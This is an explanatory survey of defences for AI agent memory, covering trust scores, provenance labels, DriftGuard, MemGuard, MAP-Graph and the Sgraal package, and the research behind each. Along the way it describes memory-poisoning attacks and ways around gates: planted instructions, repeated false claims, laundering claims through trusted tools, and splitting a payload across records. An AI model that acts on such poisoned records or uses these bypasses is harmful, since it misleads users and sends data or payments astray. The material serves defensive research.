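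Comparing records exposes isolated mistakes, such as a wrong year that the agent extracted from one of three conversations. Agreement is good evidence only when the records are independent. A summary is not independent of the message it summarises, because the agent derived one from the other. Counting the records that agree also favours older information, since five old records of a Sydney address outnumber one newer message about San Francisco. A system can also miscount the supporting records. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that counted a supporting record twice whenever the language model repeated the record's number during a merge.

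An earlier verification can catch errors that the other signals miss, because it compares the record with something outside the store. Its value depends on what it covered and when it took place. For example, a user who confirmed an address in June may have moved in July.

The number of records that depend on a memory mostly measures how much damage an error in it would do. In the Sydney example, a mistake in the home address would spread to the commute, the reminder and the restaurants. A high count is a good reason to verify a record, but it is weak evidence that the record is correct, because the agent may have derived all the others from it without ever checking it. A gate can also carry trust along the chain of derived records, as the MAP-Graph method does with its path trust.

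### A trust score for hospital records

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues combined several signals in a defence for an agent that answers questions about hospital records (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, January 2026). They tested it against MINJA, the query-only attack, using a planted instruction that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. A doctor who later asks about the first patient could get the second patient's results.

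A guard model screens each request for suspicious phrases and subtler signs of attack. If the request passes, the agent answers it by writing and running code. The guard then scores the result on whether the code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct. Further checks look for dangerous operations and for known poisoning patterns, such as an instruction to stop using a patient's number. The agent stores the record only if the final score is high enough and the record passes every critical check.

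Stored scores decay with age. At retrieval, the agent leaves out records whose decayed score is below a threshold and ranks the rest by trust and similarity to the request. The correctness check used the dataset's own answers, which a hospital would not have.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues ran 101 attack queries against the defence with each of two models:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
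|---|---|---|
| Records considered for storage | 23 | 151 |
| Records stored | 0 | 82 |
| Attacks among the stored records | 0 | 54 |
| Score of every stored record | n/a | 1.0 |
| Highest score of a rejected record | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence kept the store clean by rejecting every record, including harmless ones. With Gemini, about two thirds of what the agent stored was poison, and none of that poison would have scored below a retrieval threshold of 0.5.

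No threshold could have separated the attacks from the harmless records in the Gemini run, because the 54 attacks and 28 harmless records in the store all scored exactly 1.0. The more careful threshold calibration that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues recommend would therefore not have helped. Decay would not have separated them either, because it lowers the scores of an attack and a harmless record of the same age by the same amount.

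Harmless records from ordinary use of the agent gave some protection without any score. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the store was empty, but less than 7% of the time when the store already held six harmless records, including two about the patient concerned. Success rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three. This test used only one pair of patients, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real hospital.

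Both models are old, and a newer guard might detect more of the attacks, but its input would still be text that the attacker wrote.

### Capping trust by source

Singh makes this the main objection to trust scores based on content. To test it, Singh had a language model rate statements by how certain they sounded. The model gave an average of 0.96 to false statements written in an authoritative style, such as a claim that someone had "confirmed" and "verified" a move to MongoDB, and 0.25 to hedged statements. Singh wrote the false statements and built the scorer, so the result shows only that such a score can fail. The 54 perfect scores in the hospital test are better evidence that the problem goes beyond one scorer.

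Singh's remedy is to cap the content score with a score for the channel through which the claim arrived:

$$\text{trust} = \min(\text{provenance},\ \text{content})$$

Suppose a web page states confidently that a project has switched to MongoDB, and the claim gets a content score of 0.9 and a provenance score of 0.2. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the claim if it averaged the scores, which gives 0.55, but reject it if it used the minimum, 0.2. Better wording cannot raise that minimum, though wording hesitant enough to bring the content score below 0.2 would lower it.

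The difference grows when an attacker repeats the claim. In Nous, when a fact has two possible values, a claim with trust $r$ multiplies the odds of the value it supports by $r/(1-r)$. Suppose the agent starts with no preference, and its user then says that the project uses PostgreSQL. If the agent trusts the user at 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of PostgreSQL. The web claims then have these effects:

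| How the agent scores each web claim | Trust | Effect on the odds of MongoDB | Claims needed to overturn the user's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.9 | × 9 | 2 |
| Average | 0.55 | × 1.22 | 11 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | × 0.25 | No number is enough |

In Singh's simulation, an attacker added up to 50 false claims to a store that held four trusted ones. The minimum rule kept the true value in every trial. Keeping the latest value and trusting the content score both failed after a single false claim, and a majority count failed once there were ten. The minimum rule worked for channels with a provenance score of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

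That limit makes sense with two values, because a claim with trust below 0.5 counts against the value it asserts. This is an odd way to treat a web page, which is usually uninformative rather than evidence that the opposite is true. The protection also seems to depend on having only two values. With ten possible databases, Nous's formula would treat any trust above 0.1 as support, and six web claims at 0.2 would overturn the user's statement.

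The rule also lowers accuracy when a low-trust source is right. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a provenance score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. It was 88% where there were few conflicting claims and 21% where there were many. An agent that reads about a real change on a public web page would often keep the old value, so it is better to verify a low-scoring claim than to discard it.

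### When belief updating makes no difference

The probabilities in Nous are useful only if the agent has some idea of which claims to trust. On 385 LoCoMo questions, Singh replaced the probability calculation with a rule that kept the latest value. The share of answers that a model judged correct rose from 69.6% to 72.5%, while a stricter measure, based on word overlap, barely changed. LoCoMo's conversations rarely contain contradictory claims from sources of different quality, so the calculation had few chances to help.

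A synthetic test without a language model compared belief updating with using the latest value. When every claim had the same trust, belief updating was right 67.1% of the time and using the latest value was right 73.5% of the time. When trust matched each claim's real reliability, belief updating rose to 100%, while using the latest value stayed at about 74%.

Singh then wrote 60 scenarios in which a fact changed through statements of varying confidence. In the four types where confident statements were usually true, belief updating was 100% accurate, compared with 67% for using the latest value and 90% for a language model that read every statement. In the fifth type, where the true statements were hesitant and the false ones confident, belief updating was 0% accurate and using the latest value was 42% accurate. Real conversations probably fall between these extremes, but Singh hasn't yet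 tested any.

### Following low trust through tools and summaries

An attacker can get around the minimum rule by sending a claim through a trusted intermediary. If a trusted tool reads a hostile web page and repeats a claim from it, the claim may arrive with the tool's high provenance score. In Singh's tests, this brought the attack's success rate back to 100%. The rate fell to zero when the claim kept the web page's low score, but Singh did not build a system that could trace claims back to their original source.

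Security software has long used taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and follows it through a program. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why this is harder with a language model. Older trackers follow values between exact memory locations, but a model may summarise or translate the text until none of the original keywords remain. Untrusted text can also influence a decision without any of its wording appearing in the result.

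One solution is to store the source separately from the text and copy it whenever the text changes. When the memory system in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) merges a new fact into an old summary, the result inherits pointers to the sources of both. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, add a rule for how much authority a claim inherits:

$$\mathrm{auth}(q) \preceq \min_i \mathrm{auth}(o_i)$$

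Here $q$ is one claim in a summary and the $o_i$ are the observations that support it. Authority rises from unknown sources through external material, trusted tools, the user's history and the user's confirmed decisions to the system itself. If a claim rests on both a user's statement and a web page, it gets the web page's level. The agent's platform stores that level outside the summary, so describing a web page's suggestion as the user's usual workflow does not raise the claim's level. Only a confirmation that the platform has recorded for the same user, target and kind of action can raise it.

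In Xu and colleagues' synthetic cases, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to the attacker's action 93.3% of the time without a defence, and never with their gate and accurate labels. This result follows almost directly from the gate's rule, because all the attacks lacked a recorded confirmation and all the legitimate high-risk actions had one. It shows that the gate applies its labels correctly, but not how often a real platform would assign the wrong labels.

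### Storing the results of earlier checks

Provenance doesn't show whether a lesson works. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that learns to edit the first row of a table after filtering it. Even if the lesson comes from a real success, it can cause the agent to edit the wrong row in a table with a different order.

In MemGuard, a language model called the verifier reviews each finished task on four criteria: whether the agent completed it, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the steps ran properly, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. The verifier scores each criterion from 1 to 5, and MemGuard converts the scores into a reward between 0 and 1. If the reward is close to the borderline or the scores disagree, the verifier reviews the task twice more, once focusing on evidence and once on risk.

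MemGuard activates a lesson only if its reward is at least 0.70 and the verifier's confidence is at least 0.60. It may keep other lessons provisional, reject them, or turn them into warnings. For the table, the warning would be to check the row's identifier before editing.

The system stores each record with the reward, the confidence, the verdict, the time of the check and the conditions in which the lesson applies, such as the kind of task and the website. At retrieval, it adds points for relevance, verified quality, matching conditions, recency and successful reuse, and subtracts points for conflicts, staleness and doubts about the verification.

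Wang, Dong and colleagues tested MemGuard with four models on four benchmarks of terminal, programming and web tasks, and it had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ReasoningBank is an earlier system that distils lessons from past attempts, and the "verifier only" version checks lessons before storing them but doesn't use the results afterwards.

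| Memory system | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 68.4% | 78.2% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 73.0% | 82.2% | 63.1% | 50.2% |
| Verifier only | 73.2% | 83.3% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| MemGuard | 75.7% | 85.3% | 69.1% | 55.5% |

The comparison with "verifier only" is the most informative because both systems have the same verifier. MemGuard led by 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points across the 16 combinations, with an average of about 2.5. Part of that lead comes from merging duplicates and archiving old records, so the stored results alone probably add less.

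The verifier also makes mistakes. Wang, Dong and colleagues compared about 52,000 of its decisions on task completion with the benchmarks' own results and found that it had accepted 9.3% of failures as successes. In a smaller audit, MemGuard's later checks stopped 38 of 60 wrongly accepted lessons from becoming active. Nobody was trying to deceive the verifier in these tests, and the records were lessons about how to do tasks. A user's address is harder to verify from the log of a finished task than such a lesson is.

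### Whether a record would change the action

A doubtful record does no harm if the agent ignores it, so *DriftGuard* estimates how much each retrieved record would affect the agent's next action. The direct method is to pause the agent, remove the suspicious part of one record and compare what happens with and without it. Doing this for every record before every action would be far too slow, so *DriftGuard* makes these comparisons in advance and trains a model to predict their results.

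For each pair of runs, they recorded whether changing the record altered the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or allowed a failed task to succeed. They repeated each comparison three times and took the majority result. The trained model uses only information available before the action to estimate the probability of each effect. The highest probability is the record's risk score, and if that score reaches a threshold, another model rewrites the record to remove the harmful part and keep the rest.

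DriftGuard rewrites the record instead of deleting it because deleting even a correct address would change the agent's action. The method looks for harmful influence. A stale address contains no harmful instruction for the rewriting model to remove, so DriftGuard is better suited to poisoned records than to outdated ones.

In one set of tests on MPBench, only 4.1% of the retrieved records were harmful. DriftGuard found 55.2% of the harmful records at a false alarm rate of 10%, while Claude Opus 5, given a few examples and asked to rank the records, found 39.8%. At DriftGuard's rates, 1,000 retrieved records would produce about 23 correct detections and 96 false alarms. With so many false alarms, deleting every flagged record would be a poor choice, but rewriting them would do less damage because it aims to keep the harmless content.

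DriftGuard did better as a complete defence. The table compares its results with those of A-MemGuard, the consensus check, on Mem2ActBench, one of three benchmarks. Each pair of figures gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of tasks the agent completed.

| Attack | No defence | A-MemGuard | DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open instruction to do something else | 46.7% / 47.7% | 10.1% / 63.5% | 5.3% / 77.3% |
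| Invented past successes | 48.3% / 38.3% | 13.7% / 60.4% | 4.2% / 75.1% |
| Dormant record | 77.4% / 11.5% | 11.7% / 42.7% | 3.3% / 56.1% |

On the other two benchmarks, between 4.8% and 6.2% of attacks succeeded against DriftGuard. It added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6.2 seconds for A-MemGuard. Its threshold on Mem2ActBench was low enough that it rewrote any record with an estimated 3.3% or greater chance of one of the four effects. These tests measured agents under attack, and the downsides for honest users could be different.

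The training runs changed one record at a time. If an attacker plants the same false payment address in two records, and only one is changed, the payment still goes to the wrong address because of the other, so each record appears harmless. This method more easily detects an attack that is split across several records and needs all of them.

### When a summary drops the source and the date

Many of these estimates depend on information that a summary can discard. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a record that the user lives in Seattle. The agent may have heard this from the user or read it in someone else's report. Only the user's own statement should allow the agent to update the user's profile, but the stored sentence can be the same in both cases.

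In one study, seven models each summarised 350 pairs of conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems. The two conversations in each pair differed only in who had supplied a claim. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least some claims lost the source information that should have limited their use. The remaining combination avoided the problem by storing none of the claims in question.

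On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims that the user had not made or endorsed, stored 8.2% with their limits intact, and stored 17.8% without them. About two thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost their limits. When the instructions required the models to keep the claim, the share of all claims stored without limits rose from 17.8% to 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when the instructions also asked them to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement.

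Zhan and colleagues next gave agents the stored claims and a task that depended on them. Without source information, the agents had no way to tell whether the action was authorised, and they took it in 50.3% of unauthorised cases and 49.4% of authorised ones. Mentioning the source in the text of the memory reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the claim could authorise reduced them to 5.8%, and authorised actions rose slightly to 53.9%.

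The labels have to apply to individual claims. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest authority found anywhere in its conversation, unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorised ones. In a full test, a model assigned the labels as the agent wrote its memories. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and completed authorised tasks went from 139 to 140. The labels could not help with claims the agent had never stored.

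Ordinary software errors can remove the labels too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* describes a system that rebuilt the details of each merged record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of supporting records, which a later stage needed. The developers added an automatic test to check that the count survives. Ding and colleagues warn that no later stage can recover provenance lost this way. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a check can then examine only the record's wording, which an attacker controls.

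*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes how compression can also remove the time of an event and the session it belonged to. For example, "The user is in Lisbon until Friday" becomes "the user is in Lisbon", and the agent can no longer retire the record on Saturday. The summary also has its own date, which can make old information look new. If the agent condenses a three-year-old address into a new profile, the address appears to be one day old the next morning, and a score based on age will rate it as more trustworthy than before. To prevent this, the profile has to keep the date of the user's original statement as well as the date of the summary.

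## Use, warn, ask or block: what each decision does

A trust score has no effect until software turns it into a decision. One common scheme has four possible decisions (use, warn, ask or block), which differ in what the agent may do next and in who finds out that the memory is in doubt.

| Band | What the agent may do next | Who learns of the problem | Cost if the record was wrong | Cost if the record was right |
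|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Carry out the action | Nobody | All the harm of the mistake | None |
| Warn | Carry out the action with a notice attached | Whoever reads the notice | All the harm, unless the reader acts on it | Some attention, or a good record ignored |
| Ask | Wait for a person's answer | The person | All the harm, if the person approves without checking | An interruption and a delay |
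| Block | Not carry out the action | The user, if the agent reports it | An unfinished task | An unfinished task, for no reason |

"Warn" is the vaguest of the four decisions because the notice can go to the agent's model, the user or a log file. If an agent is about to send a parcel to an old address, the user might see an on-screen notice and stop it, whereas a notice in a log will only help an engineer trace the error afterwards.

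"Block" can mean either stopping the action or withholding the record and letting the agent continue without it. Withholding the record is often better when the agent can see the current state of the world. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested this with vision-language models moving through a simulated space that contained lethal cells. When GPT-4o relied on a stale memory of the space, it reached its goal in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. With no memory, it succeeded in 28.8% of runs and died in 28.0%. Filtering out the stale records removed most of the harm. By contrast, an agent booking a courier can't send the parcel without an address.

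### Verifying and redacting

Two useful responses fall outside the four bands. One is to verify the record with a tool, for example by looking up the address in the customer's current account. This differs from asking because no person has to answer, and from blocking because the agent doesn't give up the task. Once the agent has the result, the gate has to decide again, and the second decision can fall in any band.

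*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends treating every retrieved memory as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it against the live environment. Its example is Claude Code, a coding agent that keeps lasting notes about a project in a file but can search and read the project's files at any time. This check is easy for a coding agent but harder for an agent that remembers someone's taste in hotels, since no database holds the answer.

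The other response is to redact, which means removing part of the content and going ahead with the rest. For example, if an agent is about to send a supplier a summary that includes a customer's phone number, it can delete the number before sending the summary. This slightly changes the action the agent proposed. Redaction suits permission problems, where a record may be true but doesn't belong in the message. It does little for a stale address, because removing the doubtful part leaves the address incomplete.

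A system with only four labels has to put these responses somewhere else, or leave them to the developer.

### Four labels in a commercial package

Sgraal sells a memory gate as a software package that uses the four labels USE_MEMORY, WARN, ASK_USER and BLOCK. Its documentation is the vendor's own account, but is specific enough to show what happens to each label in practice.

Before an action, the developer's program sends Sgraal a list of memory records. Each record includes an identifier, text, a type (such as "preference" or "tool_state"), its age in days, a source trust score, a source conflict score and the number of later items that depend on it. The program also sends the field of business and whether the action is reversible. Sgraal returns a risk score from 0 to 100, a confidence score and one of the four labels.

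Sgraal takes the source trust and conflict scores as inputs, so the developer has to work them out first, including the hard problems of estimating trust. If a poisoned record arrives with a source trust of 0.9, Sgraal starts from that figure.

Sgraal also has an offline version with a separate threshold for each type of record. It gives two, 13 for identity records and 47 for tool states. The lower number suggests that the package allows much less risk in identity records, but the documentation doesn't explain which band starts at 13 or 47. A limited search found neither a full set of band boundaries nor an independent test of the scores. The product may be too new or too little used for anyone to have tested it; depscope's *sgraal*, a page in a package index, lists nine downloads a week.

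Sgraal's documentation describes a guard that a developer can wrap around a function, such as one that charges a customer's card. By default, the guard stops the function only when the label is BLOCK. If the label is ASK_USER, the guard logs a warning and the charge goes through. The developer can change one setting so that ASK_USER also stops the function, but the guard then only raises an error. The developer still has to write the code that asks the user and waits for a reply.

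Sgraal's other components treat the same labels differently:

| Component | WARN | ASK_USER | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function guard, default setting | Logs a warning and runs | Logs a warning and runs | Stops with an error |
| Function guard, set to stop on ASK_USER | Logs a warning and runs | Stops with an error | Stops with an error |
| Sgraal's guard for Node.js | Logs a warning | Not documented | Stops with an error |
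| Guard for Google's Gemini | Adds a warning to the prompt | Not documented | Returns a message without calling the model |
| Sgraal's add-on for the mem0 memory system | Withholds the record | Withholds the record | Withholds the record |

One component therefore passes a record labelled WARN to the agent, while another drops it. Another add-on, Sgraal's tool for the LangChain agent framework, returns a sentence to the model, such as an instruction not to proceed. The model can ignore that sentence, so a BLOCK in this form is only a strong warning. Liu and colleagues' agents often went ahead despite contradictory evidence in a tool's output.

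Sgraal handles verification separately from the four labels, through repair actions that fetch a record again or check it with its source. A developer who reads only the label will not trigger these actions.

Waxell's *Memory Policy* makes a similar distinction between "block", which raises an error, and "warn", which records an incident and lets the agent continue. The first of its three checks looks for forbidden items in preloaded memory, but it runs before the developer's code supplies that memory, so it may have nothing to inspect.

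Neither arrangement is unreasonable if the developer understands it. But a manager who sees "ask user" in a design document may wrongly assume that a user gets asked. Someone should test this by feeding the gate a record that produces each label and checking whether the action runs.

### MAP-Graph: trust that follows a record's ancestry

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives all the rules, constants and thresholds for its gate. The gate is designed for several agents that share one memory store, where one agent may find a document, another summarize it and a third act on the summary. It has five outcomes: Allow, Block, Reverify, Redact and AskUser. Verification and redaction are separate decisions, and there is no Warn.

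The system stores a graph that links each record to its sources and to the records it later fed into. In the main example, a poisoned document R1 leads to a memory M1, which an agent summarises as M2. The text of M2 may look harmless, but the graph still links M2 to R1 through M1.

When an agent searches the store, MAP-Graph first removes every record that the agent has no permission to read. It then multiplies each remaining record's similarity to the request by its *path trust*, and returns the top five. Path trust is a product of six factors, cut off at 0 and 1:

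$$\rho = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(S \cdot I \cdot F \cdot P \cdot V \cdot A)$$

The last column applies the published constants to M2, assuming that R1 has a stated trust of 0.80 and that none of M2's ancestors counts as highly trusted.

| Factor | How MAP-Graph sets it | Value for M2 |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, source trust | The lowest trust among the original sources, or 0.80 if none is on record | 0.80 |
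| *I*, path integrity | Starts at 1; × 0.25 for untrusted or poisoned ancestry, × 0.45 for private, × 0.15 for revoked | 0.25 |
| *F*, transformation | 1 minus 0.10 for a summary, 0.08 for an agent's message and 0.03 for each further step; at least 0.35 | 0.87 |
| *P*, permission | 1 if the agent may read the record, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| *V*, verification | 1 plus 0.05 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20 | 1 |
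| *A*, writer reliability | 0.95 by default | 0.95 |

The product is about 0.17. Without the poisoned ancestor, *I* would be 1 and M2 would score 0.66. If M2's similarity to the request is 0.9, the poison cuts its ranking score from about 0.59 to 0.15, so a clean record that matches the request much less closely can rank above it.

As with Singh's minimum rule, one very bad factor pulls the whole score down. But the default for *S* can raise a record's score when its provenance is lost, which often happens in summaries. A record taken directly from a source with a trust of 0.60 scores 0.57 (0.60 × 0.95). If the system loses track of that source, *S* becomes 0.80 and the score rises to 0.76. A low default for records of unknown origin would avoid this.

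### Four rules, applied in order

Ranking happens before the agent chooses an action. Once the agent proposes one, MAP-Graph recalculates the trust of the supporting records and applies four rules in order. A record is "affected" if any ancestor is untrusted, private or revoked.

1. If the action is high-risk and any supporting record is affected, the gate returns Block.
2. If no supporting record is left, the gate returns AskUser for a high-risk action and Reverify for a medium-risk one.
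3. If a supporting record is affected or the agent lacks permission to use it, the gate returns Block, Redact or Reverify, depending on the risk and the cause.
4. If the highest trust among the supporting records is below a threshold, the gate returns Redact, Reverify or AskUser. Otherwise it returns Allow.

The threshold is 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk action. An unpoisoned M2, with a score of 0.66, could support an answer or an ordinary booking but not a high-risk transfer. Wang, Yan and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand, but a threshold can also be calculated from the harm each kind of mistake would cause.

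With M2 poisoned, the score of 0.17 hardly matters at this stage. Rule 1 blocks a high-risk action because of the poisoned ancestor, whatever the score, and rule 3 covers the other cases. The thresholds mostly affect records that nobody has flagged.

Rule 4 is weak because it uses only the *highest* trust among the supporting records. Suppose sending a parcel depends on a well-sourced record that the user wants it sent today and a doubtful record of the address. The first record can put the action over the threshold even though the parcel may go to the wrong place. A gate that checked each premise separately would flag the doubtful address.

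The gate can add restrictions but never relax them, so if the agent proposes something more cautious than the gate requires, the gate keeps that proposal.

### What the MAP-Graph tests measured

Wang, Yan and colleagues wrote 2,700 synthetic tasks set in offices, software teams and research groups. A third of the tasks were clean, and the others involved poisoned records, private records, withdrawn permissions or high-risk actions. Four agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B, worked through each task in a fixed order. The last one proposed an action, which was not carried out in the real world.

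The evaluation compared MAP-Graph with seven alternatives. "Task success" means choosing Allow for an acceptable action, or any of the other four outcomes for an unacceptable one. "Exact decision" means choosing the right outcome out of the five. "Wrongly executed" is the share of all tasks in which the action went ahead when it should not have.

| System | Task success | Exact decision | Wrongly executed |
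|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.5% | 40.4% | 28.8% |
| Shared store, similarity search | 67.3% | 40.9% | 28.4% |
| Separate store for each agent | 69.2% | 41.6% | 25.6% |
| Adapted G-Memory (graphs of past interactions) | 66.0% | 37.6% | 29.2% |
| Adapted Collaborative Memory (private and shared tiers) | 69.1% | 41.9% | 26.6% |
| Adapted MemLineage (ancestry check before high-risk actions) | 74.4% | 51.1% | 21.2% |
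| Flat provenance (same labels, but no tracing of ancestors) | 74.7% | 46.4% | 20.8% |
| MAP-Graph | 94.96% | 72.70% | 1.5% |

The task success figure can make a gate look better than it is. A useless gate that returned AskUser for every task would score 64.4%, because 1,740 of the 2,700 actions were unacceptable. MAP-Graph scored much higher and still allowed 90.2% of the actions in the clean tasks, so its score did not come from refusing everything.

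The 22-point gap between the two scores comes from choosing the wrong kind of intervention. MAP-Graph made 737 inexact decisions. In 601, it was right to intervene but chose the wrong intervention, such as Redact instead of Block. In 95 it interfered with an acceptable action, and in 41 it allowed an unacceptable one. Of the actions it should have stopped, it chose the right kind of intervention for about 63%.

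The benchmark treats only Allow as carrying out an action, so Redact always counts as safe, but a real agent would still send the message after redacting it. MAP-Graph returned Block for just 54.2% of the tasks that called for it, and some of the remaining tasks could have caused damage in real use.

All 41 wrongly allowed actions occurred in the 450 tasks about risky actions (9.1%). No poisoned record led to an executed action, but the benchmark provides explicit fields for trust, privacy and revocation. MAP-Graph had to follow those labels through the graph, and nobody tested whether it could detect a poisoned document that had no label.

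The correct answers are 960 Allows, 1,140 Blocks, 210 Reverifies and 390 Redacts, with no AskUsers. MAP-Graph can return AskUser, but the benchmark counts that as an inexact intervention or a mistake, so the results can't show whether the gate asks at the right time. The results also don't measure how the system handles stale records. It clears its memory between tasks, path trust doesn't account for age, and a new record doesn't replace an old one.

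### Which parts of MAP-Graph do the work

Wang, Yan and colleagues then removed parts of the system and ran the same tasks.

| Version | Task success | Exact decision | Wrongly executed | Unauthorised reads that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.96% | 72.70% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Smaller exported graph | 94.3% | 71.9% | 1.6% | 0% |
| No path trust | 87.4% | 56.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
| No rules on affected records | 70.7% | 43.2% | 25.4% | 0% |
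| No gate before the action | 69.4% | 42.6% | 27.0% | 0% |
| No permission filter | 96.0% | 78.6% | 0.04% | 100% |
| None of these parts | 67.9% | 41.9% | 27.9% | 100% |

Without the final gate, the system was little better than an ordinary shared store, even though it still ranked records by path trust. The trust score helped somewhat, but the ancestry rules accounted for most of the improvement.

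Removing the permission filter improved nearly every score, because the agents had more information and the gate caught most of the misuse. It also let every observed attempt at an unauthorised read succeed. A gate placed just before the action can't prevent these reads, because by then the agent has already read the private record.

MAP-Graph's advantage over the flat-provenance system was much smaller with models other than Qwen. On a sample of 540 tasks, the flat system wrongly executed 22.6% of tasks with Qwen, but only 2.6% with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.3% with GLM-4-9B. MAP-Graph wrongly executed 2.0%, 1.3% and 0.2%, respectively. With GLM, the flat system had higher task success, at 88.9% against 86.3%. MAP-Graph still made the most exact decisions with all three models, but much of its large lead in the main test came from running the alternatives with Qwen, which rarely withheld an action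 without outside checks. Each test was run only once.

### How much a warning helps

Warning the model is the easiest of the four decisions to add because it takes only a sentence or two in the prompt. In MemGuard's prompt, for example, Wang, Dong and colleagues tell the agent to check that a memory's conditions hold, not to treat memory as ground truth, and not to follow it "when the current observation contradicts it". They list lessons from past failures separately, as constraints. MemGuard's gains came from the whole system, so they can't be credited to this wording.

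The most quoted figure for the effect of a warning is a fall in contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. It comes from *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a conference talk by Shub Argha of the software company Arcade.dev. The system Argha describes places a preamble before stored text, warning the agent that another agent wrote the text and that it may be stale. Argha reports that this reduced "one class of context contamination" in controlled testing.

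The talk's abstract appears to be the closest thing to a primary source. It doesn't name the models, give the number of trials or define contamination, and it states that some classes of attack remain unsolved. Argha is due to speak at a conference in San Jose in late October 2026 and may give more details there. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) repeats the figure in an article promoting the conference, so the article isn't independent confirmation.

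Even if the result is taken at face value, a third of cases still went wrong. AAIF calls it a large improvement and "a terrible security boundary", which seems fair. Zhan and colleagues found a smaller effect from naming a claim's source in the text of a memory. Doing so prevented far fewer unauthorised actions than their separate labels did.

A warning can't supply the current value, so it would have been little use to Hu and Ramachandran's models when they had only an outdated record. Warnings make most sense where the agent can check something in response, or where a mistake would do little harm. A specific warning probably works better than a general one. "The user mentioned movers on Monday" gives the model something to reason about, while "this record may be out of date" is true of nearly everything in the store.

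### What happens when the agent asks

Asking gives the decision to someone who may know the answer. A user can say immediately whether they still live in Sydney, which an agent can't establish by analyzing the stored record. But people stop reading questions when they get too many. Most of the evidence for this comes from agents that ask permission to run commands, and people may respond better or worse to questions about memories.

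*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. Some reports had both problems. Because every report is of something going wrong, they can't show how often people approve a bad action.

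*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners who became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore reflect tiredness rather than growing trust, so a quick "yes" at a memory gate is weak evidence that a record is correct. If the system stores that "yes" as a verification, a stale address will come back with a higher score.

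Users will also soon have little reason to check carefully if most of the records they are asked about are correct. If a gate asks about 20 records a week and 19 are correct, a user who approves them all will be right 95% of the time. Users are more likely to check each record if the gate asks less often, and only about records in serious doubt.

Developers can reduce how often an agent asks for approval in several ways. One approach, described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Many products instead let the user permanently approve a whole class of actions. This reduces interruptions, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it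 silently widens what the agent may do.

A second model can also review actions in the user's place. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this was often the only alternative commercial agents offered, and that users might have little or no control over the reviewer. The second model would also struggle with questions that only the user can answer, such as whether they have moved.

### Whether the user can judge the record

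People asked to approve an action need a prompt they can judge. A typical prompt from a coding agent shows one line of code, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security* says technical users can often assess but other people typically cannot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example that many technical users would also struggle to assess: a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

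A question about a memory can plainly state the record, its date and the reason for doubt: "Send the parcel to 12 Harbour Street? You gave this address in March, and last week you mentioned movers." An open question, such as "Where should this parcel go?", takes more effort to answer but is harder to answer without thinking, so it would suit an expensive parcel. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) takes a related precaution by using prompts that describe the action without recommending that the user approve it.

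Users know less about where a record came from than about whether it is still true. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember whether they produced ideas and texts alone or with AI. A question like "Did you tell me this, or did I infer it?" may therefore produce a confident but unreliable answer. The system should use its stored provenance for the origin and ask the user only whether the fact is true now. Lessons the agent has learned about a website or a database are even harder for the user to confirm, because the user may never have seen them.

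Users could also review the whole store in advance, but this is a lot of work. Citing earlier research, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *What should AI forget?* that people often have an incomplete picture of what an assistant remembers and how it uses those memories. They built FENCE, which lets users choose categories of information and keeps any conversation that covers them out of memory. In a study with 15 participants, people found this more usable and trustworthy than deleting records one by one. A standing rule like this can settle many privacy cases at once, but it can't settle whether an address is current, so some questions have to wait until the agent needs the answer.

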